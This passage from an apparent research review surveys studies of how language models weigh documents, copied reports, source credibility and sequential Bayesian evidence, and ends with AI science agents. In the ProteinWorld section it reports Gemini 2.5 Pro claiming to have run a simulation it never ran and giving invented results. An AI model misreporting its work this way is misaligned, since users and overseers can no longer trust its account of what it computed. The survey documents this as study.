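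The model completed 112 sentence openings, 15 times each, before and after the second stage. Some completions described a moving Earth. One about the seasons included "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center", although the surrounding text made little sense.

De Bernardis interprets the fragments as local recombinations of patterns in the text, not as reasoning towards heliocentrism, the view that the planets orbit the Sun. This is because the fragments were short and unstable, the model never developed them into a consistent account, and around 94% of its completions were only partly coherent. De Bernardis doesn't rule out that a larger model could do more.

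Comparing the two stages supports that caution. The Earth's motion came up in 8.3% of completions before the model trained on the old astronomy and in 5.7% afterwards, so training on it didn't lead the model to the idea. Completions that clearly put the Earth at the centre also fell, from 3.3% to 1.9%, while ambiguous ones rose from 41% to 55%. The model had picked up the old authors' cautious phrases, such as "it would seem", more than their doctrine.

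Some references to a moving Earth may also have remained after the filtering, since Aristotle and Ptolemy discussed the idea in order to reject it. Many of the prompts mentioned something to explain, such as planets that seem to move backwards, but the model only had to continue a sentence, not weigh two theories against the evidence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which theory the model would choose if it had to compare them.

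De Bernardis then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model that probably already knew modern astronomy, on the same old texts. Sun-centred completions fell from 21% to 3%, and Earth-centred ones rose from 8% to 16%. The share of completions that used premodern ideas, such as celestial spheres, rose from about a third to 65%. Among those completions, the share that clearly placed the Earth at the centre stayed at about 24%. De Bernardis concludes that the training mainly changed how often the model used premodern ideas, not which position it took when it used them. The Earth-centred share fits that conclusion, but the Sun-centred share of the same completions fell from 13% to 2%.

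Even before this extra training, Qwen gave Earth-centred completions 8% of the time, often after prompts in an archaic style. The theory in a model's answer can therefore depend on how old-fashioned the prompt sounds, so a single answer is a poor measure of what the model believes.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, trained GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters, only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It reproduced the style of the period much better than GPT-4o did, even when GPT-4o had 20 examples to imitate. They tested its style, not its choice of theories, but their results also suggest why instructing a modern model to ignore later knowledge isn't enough. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the answers produced under such instructions revealed the pretence, for example with a remark that something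 was not yet known in 1914.

Researchers could use beriberi, which Underwood and colleagues mention as a topic that people now understand differently, to test how a model chooses between theories. Writers once often blamed a fungus for the disease, but the cause is a diet that lacks vitamin B1. Researchers could take a model trained only on text from that period, give it records of what patients ate, and ask which explanation fits better. A model that favoured diet would be choosing the less common explanation without knowing how the dispute ended. GPT-1914 is probably too small for this, since its writing is often incoherent, but it cost only about $1,440 in computing to train.

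## Documents that disagree with each other or with the model

Most models in use today receive documents in the prompt, such as search results, that may contradict their training text or one another. Researchers can use these documents to study textual frequency on a small scale, because they control exactly how many documents state each claim.

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a question, record its answer, then ask again with a document that gives a different answer. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage, and the models kept their own answer 47% of the time, according to the summary in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). The models in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) read fluent passages that supported the contradicting answer, and followed them 96% of the time. The two studies used different models,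 but a coherent passage is probably more persuasive than one with a name swapped.

*ClashEval* (2024) separated cases where only the document was right from cases where only the model was right. GPT-4o replaced its wrong answer with the document's correct one 90% of the time, but it also replaced its correct answer with the document's wrong one 61% of the time. For Claude Opus, the figures were 90% and 31%.

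### The model's confidence in its first answer

A model that is nearly certain of its answer should need stronger evidence to change it than one that is guessing. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested whether this happens. They measured the probability a model gave to each possible answer, told it that a tool or a user had proposed one of them, and measured the probabilities again. They describe the change with this formula:

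log odds after = w × log odds before + effect of the evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the prior counts in full, so its weight, w, is 1. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models for which the researchers measured it, which means the models underweighted their priors after receiving a proposal.

In the earlier worked example of Bayes' rule, a hypothesis started out one-ninth as probable as its rival and rose to 69% after evidence favoured it by 20 to one. A model with a w of 0.4 would give it 89%. If the hypothesis had started out one-thousandth as probable as its rival, the same evidence should raise it to only 2%, but this model would give it 56%.

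Models that can detect a wrong answer in a document may still adopt it. On one set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

Larger models seem to change their answers less when given documents. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested models with real web documents on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions. A curve fitted to ten models suggests that documents move the probability of "yes" by about 18 percentage points in a model with one billion parameters and by 12 points in one with 70 billion, though individual models varied a lot. Naphade also reports a tenfold difference between two of the models, but those figures closely match the change in each model's average answer, in which shifts towards yes and no cancel out.

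*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the more changeable a fact was, the harder it was to persuade models with a document. We might expect the opposite, because training text about changeable facts, such as who holds an office, goes out of date. Changeability also predicted how hard the models were to persuade better than the fact's popularity did. Popularity is a rough measure of textual frequency, so how often a fact appears in training text may matter less here than whether the text gives a consistent answer.

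### How far the document departs from that answer

The formula also implies that a document should influence a model less if the model assigns the document's answer a low probability. Kawada and Kellis found this pattern across all twelve of their models and eight subjects. One of their examples is the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. A faulty calculator that reports 137 is especially likely to mislead a model that was already prone to that mistake.

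Plausible errors in a document can greatly reduce the accuracy of even fairly recent models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a result by Sun and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89% to 34% when a highly plausible document contradicted it. The result doesn't show how much plausibility contributed to the drop, because that would require a comparison with implausible documents.

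Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models short news reports and asked whether the claims were true. After three identical reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of false claims about invented people but only 16% of false claims that contradicted well-known facts. However, it accepted only 11% of claims that correctly updated a well-known fact, so its prior knowledge led it to reject true news as well as false.

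### What repetition should count for

Suppose a model assigns even odds to a yes-or-no claim, then reads five documents that support it. If each document's source is right 70% of the time, one report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Five independent reports apply that factor five times, multiplying the odds by about 69. Five copies of one report multiply them by only 2.3, because the copies would agree whether or not the original was right.

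Suppose a sixth document says no, and its source is right 98% of the time, which gives it odds of 49 to one. The probability that the answer is no should then be about 95% if the five documents saying yes are copies of one report, but only 41% if they are independent. The right response to a five-to-one majority therefore depends on whether the five reports are independent.

Many real documents are only partly independent of each other. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would give him slightly more evidence than the second copy, but less than two newspapers that had each sent a reporter.

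*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models the wire report mathematically. A shared source is right with some probability, and each report repeats what it said, with occasional random errors. If each report is still right 70% of the time and the correlation between any two reports being right is 0.3, then in this model the source is right 81% of the time and each report relays it correctly 82% of the time.

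Five agreeing reports then multiply the odds by only 4.3, instead of 69. A hundred would raise the odds no further, because they can only establish what their source said, and the odds that their source is right are about 4.3 to one. Even a modest correlation therefore removes most of the value of extra reports, and the odds should still favor the source that is right 98% of the time by 11 to one.

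### How models count copies

Shao and colleagues tested models against exact answers of this kind. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt included this figure, the prior probability and how strongly the reports from each source depended on one another.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three perfectly dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones, and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, counted them as 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and often just repeated the prior. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while the researchers turned reasoning off or to its minimum for Haiku and Luna, so the settings may explain some of the difference.

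The two strongest models did worse when the prompt described the dependence in words instead of numbers. On a subset of 998 problems, both matched the exact answer every time when they had the numbers, but with words Opus matched it 319 times and Sol 435 times. Some of this drop was unavoidable because the exact answer used figures that the models no longer had, and real documents rarely include such figures.

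Telling a model to count each source only once is a risky way to stop it from overcounting copied reports. Opus and Sol followed that instruction perfectly, and when the reports were independent, this left their probabilities off by typically about 21 percentage points. The same instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies, because Haiku had been overcounting them.

Metales and colleagues used a more natural task that didn't state how reliable each source was. The table shows how often four models accepted 80 false claims about invented people. Every report named a different invented outlet. For the last column, a note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

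| | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

By the standard above, three copies with the note should persuade a model as much as one report. Llama and phi4 accepted far more claims than they should have by that standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. With the note, it accepted none of the claims and also rejected true ones. Its rise from 64% to 76% without the note could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Different wording is weak evidence of independent reporting, since anyone can paraphrase a story.

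The two smaller models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. For phi4, this was partly because it ran out of space in some answers before giving a verdict. Llama responded mainly to the number of outlets. When all three copies came from the same outlet, it accepted none of the claims.

Naphade showed models either paraphrases of one document or separate documents, all opposing the model's first answer. Paraphrases changed the answer on 70% to 77% of questions, depending on the model, and separate documents on 63% to 68%. But when the answer changed, it took fewer separate documents than paraphrases, on average 1.3 to 1.5 compared with 1.7 to 2.2. Most of the documents supported their side weakly, so paraphrasing a strong one may sometimes have been more persuasive than showing several weak ones.

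Even the way a text is divided into records affects how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) split the same content into more records, which raised support for its conclusion by 10 to 33 percentage points. Wrongly merging separate records lowered support by 9 to 32 points.

Scientific literature has the same problem, because researchers often publish several papers about one clinical trial. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested GPT-5.5 on three sets of such medical papers. It correctly identified the independent report ten times out of ten on each set when asked directly. When asked to weigh the evidence, however, it gave the second paper from the same trial too much credit five times out of five. An instruction to group the papers by study reduced this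 error from four times in five to none on later sets. The model could evidently recognise the duplication but didn't use that knowledge unless prompted.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. This is a minimum because their sample left out many of the matching articles. When they simulated a stream of news and showed each model only one report from every group of detected copies, the models accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies and at most 4.2 points fewer true claims.

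This depends on detecting the copies. A detector based on shared phrases caught none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. A second detector, which checked articles for new names, figures or quotations, caught 81% to 91% of them. But it caught only 17% of real articles in which journalists had reworked the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. Neither method helps when two sources agree on a lie and write it up separately.

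### How reliable the source appears

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) varied the reliability of sources and the number of reports separately. In one test, two sources disagreed about a fictional event. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two track records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

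Being right half the time on a two-way question is no better than guessing, so a model that chooses the likelier answer should switch sides every time, which is a change of 100 percentage points. In another test, the researchers repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same evidence, then gave the second speaker separate evidence. The first two changes should have no effect, and the third should have some. The table shows the change at each step in percentage points.

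| | Track records swapped | Report repeated | Second speaker, same evidence | Second speaker, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | −7 | 8 | 20 |

All five models could identify the source with the better track record at least 98% of the time, but they differed greatly in how much that record affected their choices. None was swayed much more by repetition than by separate evidence, and for GPT-6 Sol repetition seems to have counted against a claim. In a third test, which varied track record and independence together, two models from the same company relied on different cues. Track record changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points and independence by less than one, while for GPT-5.4 the figures were 11 and 70.

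These habits can change with the prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the track records initially changed 1% of choices. The share rose to 26% when the researchers restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, and to 64% when they also organised those facts by source and added a general rule for weighing evidence.

### Repetition against credibility

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether repetition or the standing of the source influences models more. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or product, identical except for one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attributions changed the probabilities of the two answers. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

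The researchers then gave the government's version once and the social media version more prominence, in three ways:

| Presentation of the social media version | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |

All the models switched to the social media version when they saw two tables of it, even when both tables came from the same user. When a single table named two users, the models stayed with the government version. They responded mostly to how many times the text appeared. This is close to the reverse of the standard, under which a second user could add evidence but repeating the same text can't.

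Asking the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training worked better, and when combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition in Gemma 3 4B by 79% in one comparison. The researchers read the probabilities from the models without letting them reason. All 13 models are older than those that Shao and colleagues found to be almost exact.

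Famous names didn't have the same effect as official ones. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from 90% to 55%. Identical text from three rival newsrooms is a good reason to suspect a common source.

None of these experiments sets several copies from a source that is right 70% of the time against one dissenting source that is right 98% of the time. Shao and colleagues stated the reliabilities but made them equal, and Schuster and colleagues used sources of unequal reliability without giving figures. The strongest models would probably pass such a test if the prompt gave every number. A more informative test would make them work out the reliabilities from track records and spot the copies themselves.

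### Simplicity is missing from these tests

None of these studies varies the simplicity of the competing accounts. Schuster and colleagues' tables differ in a single value, such as a date of birth, so neither table is simpler. The false claims about invented people replace one name with another, and Zhang and colleagues' sources disagree about which of two states holds. Shen and colleagues, whom Schuster and colleagues cite, come closest by studying whether concise documents are more persuasive, but a short document can describe a complicated theory.

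The same method could test simplicity with a small change. Suppose two machines in a factory stop in the same minute. One document blames a single fault in the power supply, and another blames two unrelated faults, one in each machine. The prompt would give base rates that make the two explanations equally probable, and the sources would be equally reliable. The machines and faults would have to be invented, like Lombrozo's alien diseases. A model that usually chose the single fault would show a preference for fewer causes. Researchers could then add copies of the other document until the model changed its answer, to measure how much repetition outweighs that preference.

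## Updating probabilities as evidence accumulates

In research or a long conversation, evidence arrives a piece at a time, unlike the documents in the previous section, which mostly arrived together. The posterior after each piece becomes the prior for the next, so small errors can build up.

Researchers score a model's updating in two main ways. If they know the prior and how probable each result is under each hypothesis, they can calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule and compare the model's answers with them. Otherwise, they can test whether changes in the model's probabilities are predictable.

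### Predictable changes of mind

Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and is about to see a test that is right 70% of the time. The forecaster should expect a 62% chance that the test supports the claim (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), which would raise the claim's probability to about 90%. Otherwise, the probability would fall to about 63%. The rise is more likely but smaller, and the weighted average of the two outcomes is exactly 80%. A Bayesian who expected to assign the claim 85% on average after the test would already assign it 85%. Statisticians call a quantity with no expected change a martingale.

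He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They record a model's probability before and after it thinks about each of many questions, then fit a straight line:

change in probability = M × probability before + constant + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale score. Here are two imaginary models answering the same three questions:

| Probability before | Model A afterwards | Model B afterwards |
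|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 70% |

Model A's changes are −10, 0 and +10 points. The change rises by 10 points for every 30 points of initial probability, so its score is 10/30, or 0.33. Its estimates become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. Model B scores −0.33. It abandons its initial estimates more readily than a Bayesian would, a sign of over-reaction to new evidence.

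The score can't distinguish a perfect Bayesian from a model that never updates, since both score zero. A model that applies Bayes' rule correctly can also get a nonzero score if its priors are wrong. Suppose that half of the claims the forecaster considers 80% likely are true, as are half of those it considers 20% likely. The same test would then move its probability from 80% to 77% on average for the first group, and from 20% to 23% for the second. The resulting score of −0.11 looks like over-reaction but comes entirely from overconfident priors.

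### Bets that are certain to lose

Comparing a model's numbers with Bayes' rule makes sense only if those numbers behave like probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked this with a test based on betting. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate conversation, gave a non-Democrat a 55% chance. Anyone who treated these as fair prices would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a Democrat wins and 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a non-Democrat wins, losing five cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

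The researchers looked for Dutch books in 30 scenarios. Some paired an event with its opposite, some compared a broad event with a narrower one, and some described one event in two ways. Gemini gave a higher probability to Russia controlling at least 75% of the Donbas by a certain date than to it controlling at least 70%, even though the first can't happen without the second. When the related questions came up in separate conversations, the three models tested gave inconsistent probabilities more than half the time on almost every kind of scenario. When the questions came up in one conversation, Gemini did so 10% of the time and Gemma 4 31B did so once in 30.

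The test with separate conversations is harsh. It counts any difference, however small, as a failure, and the researchers sampled the answers with some randomness, so even asking the same question twice could have produced a failure. Within one conversation, a model can see its last answer and make the next one consistent with it. This consistency is enough for experiments that ask for all the probabilities together, but it doesn't mean the model has a belief that lasts from one conversation to the next.

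### Twenty Questions

Filbry and colleagues then had models play Twenty Questions, with 40 different animals to guess. The model kept a list of candidates, which it could extend during the game, and after each answer it rated how well every candidate fit the answers so far. The researchers turned these ratings into probabilities.

There is no official figure for how likely an otter is to count as "large", so the researchers calculated the correct answer from the model's own judgements. They had it estimate the probability of a "yes" for each animal and each question, then combined the estimates using Bayes' rule. If the model's probabilities for the three observed answers were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for an otter, the otter's likelihood was their product, 0.36. The game therefore tests whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other, and a model with false beliefs about the animals might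 still get full marks.

Five models played without reasoning first, and their probabilities soon drifted far from the ones their own judgements implied. In the end, they gave the right animal at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian player did, and the weakest models almost never identified it. The three models that could also reason before answering did much better when they did so. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

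### An invented world of proteins

ProteinWorld, the researchers' other test, has correct answers that don't depend on the model's opinions. A program generates eight classes of protein with made-up names and six experiments that measure their properties. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein, how its properties vary and how each experiment works. The model runs up to six experiments to identify a hidden protein and reports its probabilities as it goes.

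In a smaller example with four proteins, one experiment measures a Helix-Torsion Index of −1.47. The index averages −0.78 for the protein Xylocorein and 0.94 for Nebulase, and the reading practically rules out the other two. After allowing for how much the index varies for each protein, the reading is about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase. With equal priors, Xylocorein's probability should be 96.7%.

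Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B assigned the right protein a probability of 64.3%, which is odds of less than two to one, when the correct odds were 29 to one. With reasoning, it assigned 96.7%, and its other probabilities also matched the exact ones to three decimal places.

The full experiment had the same pattern. Without reasoning, the newer models often picked the likeliest protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the older ones did little better than guessing. With reasoning, the newer models stayed close to the exact probabilities however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as exact Bayesian inference did. The remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of space. The models also often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

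A model that gets these problems right is also correctly applying one kind of preference for simplicity. Another property in the example varies very little in Nebulase and a great deal in Xylocorein. A reading at Nebulase's average would be about 19 times as probable from Nebulase as from Xylocorein, although Xylocorein could easily produce it too. Xylocorein's wider variation makes that reading less probable, which is the same penalty that the marginal likelihood imposes on flexible hypotheses.

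In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on one another in complicated ways, and no formula gives the answer. The usual solution is to simulate many random examples of each protein and average how well they fit the results. The table shows the probabilities Gemini 2.5 Pro gave after two experiments in one small world.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Researchers' simulation |
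|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

When Gemini could only reason and not run code, it correctly worked out that it needed a simulation, but then claimed to have run one and reported invented results. Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and used approximations. When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it gave a probability of zero to two proteins whose combined probability should have been 42%. This is a serious mistake because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Once it could run Python, Gemini wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein, and it matched the Bayesian reference over the whole set of hard problems.

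Some earlier systems don't rely on language models to update probabilities. One of them, BED-LLM, uses the model only for narrow judgements, such as whether a given animal swims, and does the updating in ordinary code. Filbry and colleagues found that three reasoning models did about as well at Twenty Questions without that help. But this comparison counted correct guesses, so it doesn't show that the models' probabilities were right.

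### Entrenchment in a model's own reasoning

Other studies are less encouraging, and they seem to contradict one another. He and colleagues calculated Martingale scores for six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models forecast events, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated their confidence in each claim at each step.

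When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average for a single step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.103, a model that starts at 80% will rise about three points more per step than one that starts at 50%, and this effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling models to think critically barely helped, lowering the average score from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of 18 scores were negative, but none was clearly different from zero.

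In forecasting, predictions were less accurate when scores were further from zero. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time. This makes it less likely that the models were just starting out too cautious and then correcting themselves.

### Over-reaction to experimental results

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions in seven published datasets. Over ten rounds, they chose a few experiments at a time and saw the results before choosing more. GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option, such as a particular solvent, was to be part of the best combination.

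Akke and colleagues first had to correct a flaw in the Martingale score. Suppose a judge misreads a belief of 70% as 80%, then reads the next one correctly as 70%. The record shows a high belief followed by a fall, although the belief never changed. Random misreadings therefore push the score down. In a simulation, a perfect Bayesian scored −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after it. The scores reported by He and colleagues don't include this correction, but it would probably make them more positive, so random misreadings can't explain the entrenchment they found.

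Even with the correction, the scores for the biochemical tasks were negative in every round. The models' beliefs also moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, which is another sign of over-reaction. The first update was about three times as large as later ones. The researchers got similar results when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. These measurements rule out entrenchment in these tasks.

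Wrong priors could produce negative scores, as with the imaginary forecaster. If the models' chemical knowledge misled them, a large first correction would be sensible. But misleading chemical knowledge can't explain why the models also over-reacted when the researchers disguised the task by replacing the chemicals with unrelated words such as "Lamborghini" and "birch".

### Updates that weaken over a long game

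Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied games in which a language model had to infer its opponent's strategy, cards or role. In one game, the prompt described two types of opponent, each with fixed probabilities of playing A or B. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, seeing A in any round should double the odds that the opponent is the first type.

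The researchers trained simple classifiers to read beliefs from the activations of three open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B. The correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by round ten. Llama's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small. In the early rounds, the beliefs that the models stated when asked were even less Bayesian than those read from their activations.

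A possible reason is that the models keep track of some moves better than others. The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to recover from Llama's activations than those in the middle. The order of the moves shouldn't matter if the opponent's strategy is fixed. The review *Everything Is Prediction* cites sensitivity to the order of examples as evidence that language models are only partly Bayesian.

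The classifiers show what information the activations contain, but the models may not use it. In about 95% of games, the best move given the belief decoded from Llama or another model would have had a higher expected payoff than that model's own play.

### Why the findings differ

The four sets of experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Source of the prior | Evidence | Strength of evidence given | Beliefs read from | Main finding |
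|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Model | Mostly its own reasoning | No | Written reasoning | Entrenchment |
| Akke and colleagues | Model | Experimental results | No | Written reasoning and choices | Over-reaction |
| Sobotka and colleagues, two-type game | Model | Opponent's moves | Yes | Activations and stated beliefs | Updates weaken |
| Filbry and colleagues, ProteinWorld | Prompt | Experimental results | Yes | Stated probabilities | Nearly exact with reasoning |

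The age of the models probably doesn't explain all of this, because Akke and colleagues also let their models reason, and those models were only slightly older than most of the ones that did well on ProteinWorld. A more likely explanation is that the ProteinWorld prompt gives the probability of each result for each protein, whereas nobody can tell a chemist exactly how much a good yield with one solvent reveals about untested combinations. A model that overestimates this will overreact even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the probabilities in the ProteinWorld prompt with past measurements and having the model estimate the probabilities from them.

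Sobotka and colleagues did provide the strength of the evidence in their two-type game, but they read the activations before the model had written anything. Their result therefore fits Filbry and colleagues' finding that models update badly when they can't reason first. The models in the study by He and colleagues could reason but mostly had no new data, so they may have kept producing arguments for their existing positions. These models are also the oldest of those that reasoned, and newer ones might do better.

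Models similarly over-reacted in Kawada and Kellis's experiments, giving their own priors too little weight after a user or tool proposed an answer. A model could therefore be slow to revise its answer when reasoning without new input, yet revise it easily when something new appears in the prompt.

### Teaching models to update

Models can also learn from examples to update probabilities better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights and was then told which one the user preferred. Some users cared about price, others about departure time, duration or the number of stops, and the model had to infer these preferences from the users' choices.

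Without extra training, most models hardly improved after the first round. The researchers then trained three small models in two ways. One method used examples from an assistant that already knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The other used examples from an exact Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy in the final round, where random guessing would score 33%.

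| | No extra training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian assistant itself scored 81%, and human volunteers scored 47%. A model can learn more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, even when they are wrong, than from the right answers. In the first round, nobody could work out the right answer from the evidence, so a model learns little from seeing it. The Bayesian assistant's guess is the best conclusion from the evidence so far, and a model can learn how to reach it.

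The skill transferred to other tasks. Although Gemma had trained only on flights, its accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at choosing products in an online shop.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the training had changed inside Gemma. The version trained on Bayesian guesses chose the same flight as the exact Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. Its activations also contained more accurate beliefs about the user. When the researchers copied those beliefs into the other version, its choices improved but didn't fully catch up, so training on Bayesian guesses had also improved how the model turned beliefs into recommendations.

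All these models date from 2024, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models or reasoning models would benefit.

### Where the prior comes from

Qiu and colleagues also tried the task with 500 real people as users. The untrained models still didn't learn from the users' choices, but they did well from the start. The researchers think they did well because real people's preferences are easy to guess. Most people want cheaper flights, and according to *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), untrained models often assume everyone does. That prior doesn't fit the simulated users, who were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones.

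A model can therefore update badly from a good prior, or update well from a bad one. Suppose that Nebulase and Xylocorein are equally common in nature, but papers mention Nebulase 50 times as often because it is easier to study. A model that took its prior from those mentions would start with odds of 50 to one for Nebulase. The reading that favours Xylocorein by 29 to one would then raise Xylocorein's probability to only 37%, when it should be 97%. The model would have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and its probabilities would pass the betting test.

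ProteinWorld can't reveal this kind of error, because the prompt supplies the prior and the names are new. The Martingale score might detect it over many questions, but it would look like over-reaction, since the evidence would keep moving the model away from its starting point. Akke and colleagues may have found a real case. When the prompt named a protein called TrpB, GPT-5.4 chose aromatic amino acids too often, although they gave worse results on average. TrpB is part of the enzyme that makes tryptophan, an aromatic amino acid, so the model may have associated the name with aromatic amino acids.

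The problem would matter in practice if researchers took their priors from text. Filbry and colleagues say a prior could come from the existing literature. *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression analysis* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) examines asking language models for one. A prior from either source could inherit reporting bias.

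Enough evidence will correct a bad prior. A second independent reading as strong as the first would raise Xylocorein from 37% to 94%. If each reading favoured Xylocorein by only two to one, it would take six to put it ahead. Evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis the model never considers, which is why Filbry and colleagues told the models playing Twenty Questions not to leave out obscure animals, and let them add new candidates after each answer.

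## AI agents doing scientific research

In many of the experiments in the previous section, the researchers supplied the hypotheses. A scientist has to think of them, choose experiments and decide what the results mean. An AI agent attempts this with a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a simulation, and receives the result. A preference for frequently written hypotheses could affect which ideas the agent tests and whether it abandons them.

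### How agents treat evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required the agent to infer something hidden, such as the wiring of a circuit, the ions in a solution or the structure of a molecule. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

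The researchers then analysed a sample of traces, the written records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each passage that stated a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, a change of belief or a commitment to an answer. It then linked related passages, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers defined good and bad patterns of links and counted the traces that contained each one. On 25 traces, Claude's labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

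| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Never changed a belief | 71% |
| Gathered evidence and carried on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

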